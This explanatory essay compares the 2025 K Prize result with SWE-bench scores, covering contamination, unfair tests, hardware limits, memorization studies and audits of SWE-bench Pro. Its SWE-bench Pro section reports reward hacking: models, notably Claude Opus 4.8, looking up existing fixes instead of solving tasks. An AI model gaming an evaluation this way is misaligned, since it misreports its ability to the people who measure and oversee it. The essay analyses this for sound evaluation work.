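# The K Prize result and what SWE-bench scores say about AI coding ability

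## What were SWE-bench and the K Prize testing?

The K Prize, or Konwinski Prize, is a programming contest for AI systems. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, launched it in December 2024. He offered $1 million for the first open AI system that could fix 90% of a set of real problems reported by software users. The first round ended in July 2025, and the winning entry fixed 7.5% of the problems. At the time, the best AI systems were scoring about 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of the same kind.

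Both tests draw on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Each project keeps its code and the history of every change in a repository. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an issue, which is a written report. A developer with a solution proposes it as a pull request, and if the people who run the project accept it, they merge the change into the code and close the issue. Public projects have done this many thousands of times, leaving a large stock of real problems with known answers. In 2023 Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues turned some of these problems into a test for language models called SWE-bench ("SWE" stands for software engineering).

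### How a SWE-bench task works

Each SWE-bench task comes from one resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the AI system gets the original text of the issue and a copy of the project's code from before the fix, and must edit the code to fix the problem. It does not see the human-written change that closed the original issue, which is called the reference fix or gold patch.

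The grading is automatic. Programmers write unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and check the result, and the pull request behind each SWE-bench task includes some. SWE-bench labels these tests FAIL_TO_PASS because they fail on the old code and pass once the reference fix is in place. They check whether the AI system has solved the issue. A second group, PASS_TO_PASS, consists of tests that pass both before and after the reference fix. These regression tests catch changes that solve one problem but break something else. The AI system sees neither group while it works, and it gets credit only if both groups pass.

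One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that a function, `kernS`, crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The hidden test runs `kernS` on that expression and checks that it returns the right result. An AI system can repair the function in any way, since the tests check only how the code behaves.

The system being tested is usually a coding agent, a language model plus software that lets it read files, edit code and run commands. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier selection of the tasks, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the software. A SWE-bench score therefore measures the whole system, and two scores for the same model may not be comparable.

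### How OpenAI selected SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, one of the risks it monitors. When its staff looked closely at the tasks, they found that many were unfair and some were nearly impossible.

Their main example comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that one function accepted a setting, `copy`, but ignored it, and asked whether they were missing something. The project's developers decided to phase the setting out. The hidden test passes only if the new code displays a deprecation warning in the exact words the developers settled on while discussing the pull request. AI systems aren't given that discussion, and the issue doesn't mention a warning, so a sensible fix would almost certainly fail.

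Some tests could also fail because of the grading machine's operating system or Python version, as OpenAI recalled in a later post, *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 tasks chosen at random from the full set. Three developers independently reviewed each task. They rated two possible faults from 0 to 3: too little information in the issue to work from, and tests that might reject a correct fix. OpenAI removed a task if any reviewer rated either fault 2 or 3.

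OpenAI conceded that this filter was probably too strict. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Together with a check for other major faults, this removed 68.3% of the tasks and left roughly 540. OpenAI kept as many of the longest tasks as it could, filled the remaining places at random, and published the final 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

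Most of these tasks are small. The reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take a developer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour. Those estimates assume the developer can work out the solution, so we can infer little from them about how often a typical programmer would succeed.

GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, scored 16% on the original test and 33.2% on the filtered one. Part of that rise may come from an easier mix of tasks. But OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the filter had mostly removed impossible tasks. So the original SWE-bench had understated AI systems' ability. The review didn't address the opposite problem, that a system might score well because it had already seen the answers.

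### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a test's problems or answers. The model may then recall a solution instead of working one out, in which case its score overstates how well it would do on new problems.

Konwinski gave two reasons for expecting this with SWE-bench. First, its creators publish the test set, so anyone who wants a high place on the leaderboard can train on it. Second, the issues and code come from public GitHub repositories, which most models train on extensively. A current copy of SymPy's code, for example, already contains the repaired `kernS`. A developer could therefore contaminate a model unintentionally, without downloading SWE-bench, even if the list of tasks were secret.

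In the post that introduced SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI warned that the internet text used to train large models probably included the tasks. All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were old, public issues, like the ones OpenAI had thrown out.

Some people who run AI contests propose a stricter standard. Staff at Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for machine-learning competitions, have spent more than a decade watching entrants find accidental shortcuts to the answers. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) proposed treating any test as leaked from the moment someone posts it online or sends it over a network to a model. By that standard, SWE-bench was compromised on the day it came out. The rule may be too strict as a description of what has happened to each test, since leaked questions don't always end up in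 a model's training data. It is easier to defend as a precaution, because outsiders usually can't inspect that data.

### How the K Prize worked

Konwinski announced the K Prize at NeurIPS, a large annual AI research conference, on December 11, 2024. Kaggle hosted the contest. His team adapted the software that SWE-bench uses to collect its tasks, with advice from Jimenez and Yang. Konwinski said the contest was meant to measure how AI coders do "when they can't cheat," show a better way of building benchmarks, and advance AI in the open.

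The K Prize's central idea was to write the test after the entries were in. Teams had until March 12, 2025 to submit, and 616 of them did. Konwinski wrote in *K Prize round one closed; what's next* that his team would start collecting issues only after that deadline. According to Sculley and colleagues, the entries stayed frozen for three months while new issues accumulated on GitHub. Kaggle then ran the entries on those issues.

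This order makes it close to impossible to train on the answers, because training had ended before the organizers picked any issues. It would be far-fetched, but an entrant could find unreported bugs before the deadline, train a model on the fixes, report the bugs afterward and hope that the organizers chose them. The freeze also doesn't stop a model from knowing a project's code very well from training, even though it may never have seen the bug in question. That knowledge is arguably fair, since a human developer on the project would have it too.

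Freezing the entries would not have stopped an agent with internet access from looking up the answers. SWE-bench's method needs a human fix, with tests, before it can grade anything, so the fixes for the K Prize issues were already on GitHub by the time of scoring. Sculley and colleagues write that in Kaggle's code competitions, entrants hand over their models and Kaggle runs them on isolated machines with no network access. They describe this as a general practice and do not list it among the K Prize's own rules, but it is consistent with the rest of the contest.

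The prize was only for open-source code and open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. That excluded the products of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Konwinski said he chose this rule because he was enthusiastic about open source and the communities that form around it. He also hoped to attract small independent developers (Albergotti, 2024, *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems*) and to encourage progress that doesn't depend on ever larger models. The rule also had a practical benefit, because Kaggle can copy an open-weight model onto its own machines and keep it unchanged. A closed model runs on its owner's servers, so Kaggle would have to send the test questions to that company and trust it not to keep them or update the model during the three-month wait.

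Konwinski put up the prize money himself. The first entry to reach 90% would earn $1 million, and the best entry would get at least $50,000 however low its score, according to Albergotti. The 90% target was ambitious, since the top score on the SWE-bench website was 55% when the contest opened, even with closed models eligible there. Developers discussing the launch online quoted a total prize pool of $100,000 to $1,225,000, depending on the scores, but neither Konwinski's posts nor the Kaggle paper confirms that range.

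The limits on hardware and time are just as uncertain. Kaggle provided computing power for entrants who lacked their own. The figures that circulated among developers were four Nvidia L4 graphics processors and about four to six minutes per issue. Neither Konwinski nor Kaggle's staff gave these numbers in their published accounts, so they are best treated as approximate. If they are right, the K Prize was partly a test of what can be done on modest hardware in a short time.

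The scoring rule is a more interesting gap because it affects how an entrant should play. SWE-bench counts solved tasks, so a wrong fix scores the same as a blank. The K Prize may have deducted points for wrong fixes. In an entry dated June 11, 2025, before the final results, CLIST, a website that tracks programming contests, showed an entrant in 526th place with a score of −1. One rule that could produce this score gives a point for each correct fix, subtracts a point for each wrong one, ignores skipped issues and divides the total by the number of issues. Under that rule, an agent that attempted 120 issues and fixed 9 would score (9 − 111)/120, or −0.85, which is worse than the 0 it would get for attempting nothing. This formula is a guess, and the −1 could also be a placeholder for an entry that crashed. If there was a penalty, a sensible agent would have held back every fix it doubted,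 including some that were correct.

### The result

Konwinski had promised winners for June 11, 2025, but the announcement came about six weeks late. ITC.ua's *The winner of the world's first vibecoding tournament solved only 7.5%* quoted his July 24 post, in which he described the winner as a "solo builder from Brazil" who had correctly closed 9 of 120 issues and would receive $50,000. The winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, would have needed to fix 108 issues to win the $1 million prize.

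The 7.5% is the share of issues fixed, which is also what SWE-bench reports, so the two scores are at least on the same scale. With only 120 issues, chance in the selection alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 14%. That whole range is far below the scores on SWE-bench Verified.

The other teams did worse. After the final scoring, CLIST listed the 13th-place entrant with a score of 0.00, so at most 12 of the 616 teams scored clearly above zero. If wrong fixes did carry a penalty, almost every team would have scored at least as well by submitting nothing.

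A second round would have helped show whether the first was a fluke. In March 2025 Konwinski wrote that his team was working on the next phase, but there is no public sign that it took place. As of the end of July 2026, his blog had no later post about the K Prize, and its next entry on any subject was published that month. The Laude Institute, which funds computer scientists and worked with Konwinski on the prize, lists it among its early projects and doesn't mention another round. The 120 issues from 2025 can't substitute for a new round, because they and their fixes have been public for more than a year and newer models may well have trained on them.

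## Why was the winning K Prize score so far below SWE-bench scores?

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) puts the best SWE-bench Verified score around August 2025 at 74.9%, about ten times the K Prize winner's 7.5%. That score came from GPT-5, a closed model that OpenAI released that month, two weeks after Konwinski announced the K Prize result.

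According to *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI's explanation of how it runs the test, developers often drop tasks that don't run reliably on their machines, and OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477 of the 500. Counting the other 23 as failures would lower GPT-5's score to about 71%, which hardly changes the comparison.

When Konwinski (2024) launched the contest, he wrote that he had always wondered how the SWE-bench leaderboard would change if the test set weren't public. The tenfold gap doesn't answer that question by itself, because the two scores also come from different models, running on different hardware, on tasks selected in different ways, and perhaps under different scoring rules. Each of these differences could lower a score without any contamination.

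### Chance

The range of about 4% to 14% for the winner's score comes from the Wilson interval, a common way to put a margin of error on a small proportion:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (9/120, or 0.075), n is the number of issues (120), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 0.088 ± 0.048, or 4.0% to 13.6%. A system that could fix 74.9% of such issues would fix about 90 of the 120 on average, so bad luck can't plausibly explain fixing only 9.

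An agent's score also varies from one run to the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two kinds of agent software. The score from a single run could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Even a 6-point difference, though large relative to a score of 7.5%, is small relative to a 67-point gap.

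If anything, luck probably helped the winner. The top entry out of 616 likely scored higher than it usually would.

### Weaker models

GPT-5 could not have entered the K Prize because it is a closed model and was released after the March 2025 deadline. A fairer comparison uses the SWE-bench Verified scores of open models from around that time. *SWE-Swiss* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects many of these scores and presents a way to train a small model to fix GitHub issues. The table adds Llama3-SWE-RL-70B, which Meta trained from Llama 3 by rewarding code changes that resembled the human fixes. The last column assumes the hardware that developers reported for the K Prize, four Nvidia L4 processors with 24 GB of memory each.

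| Model | Parameters | SWE-bench Verified | Multiple of 7.5% | Fits in 96 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 49.2% | 6.6 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 42.0% | 5.6 | No |
| Llama3-SWE-RL-70B | 70 billion | 41.0% | 5.5 | Only if compressed |
| SWE-Gym-32B | 32 billion | 32.0% | 4.3 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 32 billion | 30.2% | 4.0 | Yes |

The two DeepSeek models were too large for the contest. Among models that might have fit, the gap falls from 10 times to between 4 and 5.5 times. So the choice of models explains much of the gap, but a lot of it remains.

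The entrants' main disadvantage was that they had to use small, open models, not that the K Prize deadline fell five months before GPT-5's release. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model that Anthropic released about two weeks before the deadline, had already scored 70.3% on SWE-bench.

Small models improved quickly afterward. He and colleagues started from the Qwen model in the table and raised its score to 60.2%. But they trained it partly on the output of a DeepSeek model released in May 2025, too late for K Prize entrants to use.

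### Hardware and time

Developers normally store each parameter in two bytes, so a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 GB of memory, leaving 32 GB for the text it is working on. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB, so an entrant would have had to compress it, which usually reduces accuracy.

Speed is a tighter limit. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), a model like Qwen2.5-32B has to read all its parameters from memory. Four L4s, each reading about 300 GB per second, need at least 0.05 seconds to read the 64 GB of parameters. That allows at most 19 tokens per second for a single answer, or about 5,600 in five minutes. During training, He and colleagues let their model write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, which would take about half an hour at that speed. An entrant could generate more tokens in the same time by compressing the model or writing several answers in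 parallel. Still, if the reported limit of four to six minutes per issue is right, there was little time for long reasoning.

The 30.2% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct depends on repeated sampling, in which the system writes many candidate fixes and picks one. In tests by He and colleagues, their own model scored 45.0% with one candidate per issue and 60.2% with many, while a DeepSeek model went from 43.2% to 57.8%. Both would lose about a quarter of their score without repeated sampling. If Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did too, it would score about 23%.

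When the prize launched, a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, called a 90% score "pretty much impossible" under these limits, because no model that could run on such machines in the time allowed could be that much better than the leading models. This was a sound reason to doubt that anyone would win the $1 million, but we can't use it to predict whether the top score would be 7.5% or 40%.

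Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, has the best measurements of how computing resources affect coding tests. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, under six limits on computing resources. It kept the model, agent software and tasks the same. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one.

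Raising the resource limit to three times the recommended amount prevented most crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Raising it further let agents use methods that had not been possible under lower limits. On one statistics task, for example, some models began by installing a large set of standard libraries, and under a tight limit they ran out of memory before writing any of the solution.

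The effect on SWE-bench was smaller. Anthropic gave agents up to five times the usual memory on 227 tasks, with ten attempts at each, and the score rose by only 1.54 points.

A difference of 1.54 points is trivial next to the gap between the K Prize and SWE-bench scores. But Anthropic changed only the resources of the machine where the agent ran its commands, not Claude's size or speed. The K Prize limits applied to the model too, so they probably lowered entrants' scores by far more than that. Anthropic noted that time limits can also affect scores but didn't say by how much.

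Internet access may matter more than memory. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tested two models on SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI's harder successor to SWE-bench. When Cursor restricted internet access and sealed off the projects' version history, where an agent can find the real fix, the scores fell by 14 and 21 points. If Kaggle kept the K Prize entries offline, as it usually does in code competitions, they couldn't look anything up. Cursor's figures come from newer models on a different test, so they don't show how much of GPT-5's 74.9%, if any, came from finding answers this way.

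### Unscreened tasks and the scoring rule

Konwinski doesn't mention a human review like the one behind SWE-bench Verified in either of his posts about the contest. If nobody reviewed the 120 issues that way, they were more like the original SWE-bench, which had many unfair tasks.

Screening the tasks could have a big effect on scores. GPT-4o's score roughly doubled when OpenAI moved from the original SWE-bench to the screened version. Contamination probably doesn't explain the rise, because the screened tasks are a subset of the original ones.

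Together, these adjustments might close the gap. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 30.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Without repeated sampling, its score might be 23%, and on unscreened tasks that might halve to 11%, inside the K Prize winner's interval of 4.0% to 13.6%. The same adjustments would lower the score of Llama3-SWE-RL-70B, which also relied on repeated sampling, from 41.0% to about 15%, just above the interval.

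This rough calculation uses ratios from other models and assumes that entrants couldn't make much use of repeated sampling and that nobody screened the issues. The new issues may also have been harder or easier than SWE-bench's for reasons unrelated to screening. Still, the calculation shows that a score near 7.5% would not have been very surprising even if contamination had no effect.

If the K Prize penalized wrong fixes, the expected score would fall further because agents would be more cautious. Suppose a wrong fix lost as many points as a correct one earned, and an agent had a 40% chance of fixing each of 40 issues. On SWE-bench, it would attempt them all and fix about 16. Under the penalty, attempting them all would gain about 16 points and lose about 24, so it should skip them. In a test of 120 issues, skipping those 40 would lower the share it fixed by about 13 percentage points.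 However, the evidence for a penalty is weak, and the earlier calculation doesn't depend on one.

### What is left for contamination

Contamination is the remaining possible cause, but the size of its effect can't be determined from the K Prize result. The other causes might account for the whole gap, but the estimates of their effects are each imprecise enough that contamination could also have contributed.

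Comparing only open models doesn't rule out contamination either. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 both came out after the SWE-bench issues and their fixes were public, so part of the 30.2% and the 41.0% may come from memory. If so, some of the apparent effect of harder conditions is really contamination. OpenAI later found that leading models could recite details of some tasks or their fixes, but that doesn't show how many points they gained from memorization.

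### How the press reported the result

Several news summaries left out who had competed. Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* reported that "top AI models solved just 7.5% of coding tasks." This is wrong, because the top models at the time were closed and the contest rules excluded them. A few lines later, it says the contest was meant to challenge "smaller models," which conflicts with its opening line.

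The K Prize measured the best that 616 teams could do with open-weight models, probably on modest hardware, on problems the models had not seen. Latif (2025), in *AI Coding Contest's First Winner Scores Just 7.5%*, took the winning score as a sign of "how far AI still has to go" with real software problems. ITC.ua compared it with SWE-bench scores and concluded that there were obvious questions about how well AI coding works in the real world. There may well be such questions, but this contest gives little reason to raise them about the systems that most professional programmers were paying for in 2025.

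### An experiment that would separate the causes

Running the K Prize entries, starting with the winner, on SWE-bench Verified with the contest's hardware, time limit and scoring rule would help explain the gap. If the winner again scored around 8%, weak models and tight limits would be enough to explain its result. If it scored 30%, the difference would have to come from the tasks. Either the new ones were harder or less fair, or the model had already seen the old ones.

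The other would run leading closed models on the 120 K Prize issues, without internet access but with their usual computing power. The best choice would be a model whose training ended before the issues appeared, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A score near its 70.3% on SWE-bench Verified would mean that neither contamination nor unfair tasks had made much difference for that model, while a score of 20% would mean that at least one of them had.

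To tell those two apart, developers would have to review the 120 issues as they did for SWE-bench Verified, so that the researchers could count only the fair ones. If the reviewers rejected the same share as before, about 38 issues would remain, which is enough to distinguish a success rate of 10% from one of 70%, but probably not 10% from 20%.

None of this would be especially hard, because Konwinski required winning entries to use open-source code and open-weight models, so other people should be able to rerun them. Yet nobody appears to have published either set of runs. The closest substitute is SWE-rebench, which tests leading models on recent GitHub issues. According to AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results*, one round in 2026 used issues filed in 46 repositories between January 2 and March 1 of that year. Those results can't explain the K Prize winner's score, because the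 models and issues are different.

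## Are SWE-bench scores inflated, and by what?

SWE-bench scores contain errors in both directions, and it is hard to say which were larger for the models of 2025. A score is too high if the model already knew the answers, whether from training or from looking them up during the test, or if weak tests accept wrong fixes. It is too low if overly strict tests reject correct fixes.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

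By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits of the models or flaws in the test. It examined the 138 tasks that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

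In February 2026 OpenAI reported that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. It considered these tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or person. All of them had passed the human screening in 2024.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that pass only one way of writing the fix. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for behavior the issue doesn't describe. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but the original pull request fixed three, and the tests cover all three. Another 5.1% had other problems.

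If nobody could pass any of the 82 tasks (59.4% of 138) without outside knowledge, a perfect programmer who lacked it would score 418 out of 500, or about 84%. A system that scored 75% by solving only fair tasks would have solved 375 of the remaining 418, or 90%, so its score would understate its ability.

The true ceiling could be higher, because a model might pass some of the flawed tasks by guessing well. It could also be lower, because OpenAI didn't audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, and some of those may be unfair too.

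The best models now score well above 84%. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, scored Claude Opus 5 at 97% on September 1, 2026, with models from DeepSeek and OpenAI just behind. That is 485 of the 500 tasks, so Claude must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have guessed well, or the engineers may have been too pessimistic, but a model that already knew the answers would also get this result.

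### Answers the models already knew

OpenAI had seen signs of this in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that isn't explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's release notes rather than from SWE-bench.

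OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in SWE-bench Verified, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their fixes:

- GPT-5.2 gave the exact condition that a Django fix had added, after seeing one short hint.
- Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic, named the file and function that another fix had changed and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
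- Gemini 3 Flash, from Google, wrote out details of an issue and its fix, including the correct line numbers, when given only the task's ID.

GPT-5 could see the reference fixes while asking the questions, so it could have given answers away. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. The examples are convincing evidence that all three companies' models had trained on some of the answers, but OpenAI didn't say how many tasks each model could recite.

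### Comparing old tasks with new ones

One way to estimate the effect of memory is to test the same models on old and new tasks. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues at Nebius, a cloud-computing company, built a system for this in *SWE-rebench* (2025). Their software searches GitHub for resolved issues in Python projects, works out how to install each project, and checks the tests the same way SWE-bench does. Every model uses the same simple agent and attempts each task five times. The leaderboard marks any score that includes issues older than the model.

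The table compares open models on SWE-bench Verified and on issues from March and April 2025.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New issues | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% | 62% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 62% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 82% |
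| Llama-4-Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 65% |

Every model did worse on the new issues, but memorization may not be the reason. SWE-rebench uses software to assess the quality of its tasks, and the software's predictions of whether a task's tests were fair matched human reviewers' judgments only 67% of the time. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that unfair tasks may lower the scores. GPT-4o's score on the unscreened SWE-bench was only 48% of its score on SWE-bench Verified, so poor screening alone could explain every drop in the table.

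The two versions of DeepSeek-V3 offer a better comparison, since they were tested on the same tasks. The March version scored 4.5 points higher than the December one on SWE-bench Verified but no higher on the new issues. We would expect this if DeepSeek's extra training had included SWE-bench tasks or something close to them. However, the March version also scored 2.6 points higher on a set of issues from January 2025, so this is weak evidence.

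Leading models have since narrowed the gap. AI Productivity reported that Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 65.3% of SWE-rebench's issues from early 2026, when the top score on SWE-bench Verified was about 81%.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested more directly for memorization in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*. They gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the name of a project and the text of an issue, but none of the code, and asked which file needed fixing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file in 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and for 55% of issues from seven other popular Python projects. (The paper's summary gives 53% as the best result on those projects, but its chart shows slightly higher scores for two models.) When the researchers excluded issues that mention the file, o3 still scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified and 47% on the other projects.

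That comparison is weak evidence about whether models remember particular answers, because some projects have a more predictable layout than others, and knowing where Django keeps its code is ordinary expertise. Comparing old and new issues from the same projects is more useful. The researchers took 200 tasks from the original SWE-bench, excluding everything in SWE-bench Verified, and collected 217 mostly newer issues from the same projects. All ten models did worse on the newer set, by 9 to 19 points. Screening can't explain the gap, because OpenAI had approved neither set.

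The models' code also matched the human fix more closely on older tasks. The researchers deleted the functions that the fix had changed and asked models to write them again without seeing their specifications. On SWE-bench Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in Claude 4 Opus's code matched the human fix, compared with 18.2% on the newer issues.

So models do seem to remember specific SWE-bench tasks, but it is unclear how much this helps their scores. A coding agent can search the project for the right file, so remembering its name may only save time. Newer issues may also be harder, for instance because developers fixed the simpler bugs years ago.

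*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to separate the effect of memory from that of difficulty. It kept the tasks but disguised the projects. Software renamed files, classes and functions (a class called `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered the code, reworded the issue, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. A model's score should fall if it relies on recognizing the code and stay about the same if it works through it.

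All four models they tested did worse:

| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini's drop isn't quite comparable to the other models' drops, because the researchers ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. For the other models, new names lowered scores the most, and rewording the issue had little or no effect.

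The disguise might also lower scores by making code harder to read. To check, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise doesn't make the code harder to read, but the test covered only one model and a small sample. If the disguise had hurt as much as it did on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini would have solved 14 or 15 tasks, and chance could hide a difference that small.

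GPT-5.4-mini scored 29.5 points lower on the new tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. In a rough breakdown, disguising the old projects accounts for 11.2 of those points. The other 18.3 must come from harder or less fair tasks, plus any benefit from memory that remained after the disguise. Some of the 11.2 points reflect legitimate knowledge, since a developer who had worked on Django for years would also struggle if someone renamed everything in it.

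### Wrong fixes that pass

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that those files don't necessarily cover everything a different fix could break.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests, then compared each AI-written fix with the human one. When the fixes behaved differently, two of the researchers checked the case by hand. One task, from the plotting library seaborn, required code to handle missing data. The original test covered only rows where both x and y were missing. An IBM agent's fix passed that test but crashed when only x was missing.

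The researchers also repaired the software that reads SWE-bench's test results, which had misread the names of many tests. Altogether they found 345 wrong fixes that SWE-bench had marked as passing, 169 of them on SWE-bench Verified and the rest on the smaller SWE-bench Lite. The 169 came from 45 agents, so each agent lost fewer than four passes on average, which lowered its score by less than one percentage point. The top agent lost seven, and its score fell from 55% to 53.6%.

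Wang, Pradel and Liu also found errors when they examined fixes from three systems on SWE-bench Verified. On average, 7.8% of the fixes that passed were wrong, according to a summary in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026). *SWE-ABS* (2026), which used stronger tests, estimates that about one in five passing fixes on SWE-bench are wrong. These estimates would lower a score of 75% by about 6 or 15 points. The larger one may be too high, because stronger tests can also reject good fixes. Many of the errors are real, though. Of 100 rejected fixes that the SWE-ABS researchers examined, 46 had faulty logic and 29 solved only part of the problem.

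### The same problems on SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had designed to resist contamination. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) had reported scores of only 23% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI found fewer signs of memorization on this test, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But the top score reached 80.3% within eight months, and OpenAI decided to audit SWE-bench Pro too.

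OpenAI published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

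Most of the flaws lower scores, because overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions cause good fixes to fail. Weak tests raise scores, and they were the problem the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the tasks. That leaves about 25% of the tasks with flaws that lower scores. If no model could pass those fairly, the highest fair score would be about 75%, below the 80.3% that the best model had already reached. This estimate is rougher than the one for SWE-bench Verified because many tasks had several flaws.

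Some models raised their scores by looking up existing fixes. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes tests that Cursor ran on SWE-bench Pro and published in June 2026. Cursor had 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed by an AI model, which concluded that in 63% of the successful ones, Claude had found the existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor blocked these look-ups, Claude's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

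Successes with a look-up made up about 55 of Claude Opus 4.8's 87.1 points, or 63%, but its score fell by only 14 points because it could solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. The problem seems to be recent, since the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. OpenAI's models also generally lost less than Opus 4.8. The size of the effect depends on the instructions too, as models looked for the answer more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

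The makers of SWE-bench had already closed one of the routes that Cursor found, but Cursor was using older copies of the test environments. Scale AI responded more extensively in October 2026 with *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revised test that blocks internet access while the agent works. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. Over half of the repairs were to the grading software or the environment, and most of the others spelled out a requirement that the tests already enforced. Whenever the team edited an instruction, an engineer who hadn't seen the original had to solve the task from the new text.

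Another team's work supports Cursor's finding. One leading model had copied the existing fix on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the team blocked access to those fixes, the model solved only 237 of the 351.

Even without look-ups, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks left in the repaired test, and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%. The team looked closely at 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every system had failed 18 of them before the repairs, and the leading systems now all solve 15. This is good evidence that unfair tasks had been holding scores down, but it doesn't rule out that the models remembered solutions from training. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the code fixes were public before the models came out, and that blocking the internet doesn't remove what a model has already learned.

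### A proposal for audit trails

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail." Anyone who publishes a score would have to explain how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, and what they did to prevent leaks. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they would report a separate score for it. The same rule would apply to AI companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders currently can't check.

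Companies already disclose a little about memorization. Anthropic, for example, said in a footnote to its release of Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks had flagged possible memorization on some SWE-bench tasks. But readers can't work out from the footnote what the score would be without those tasks.

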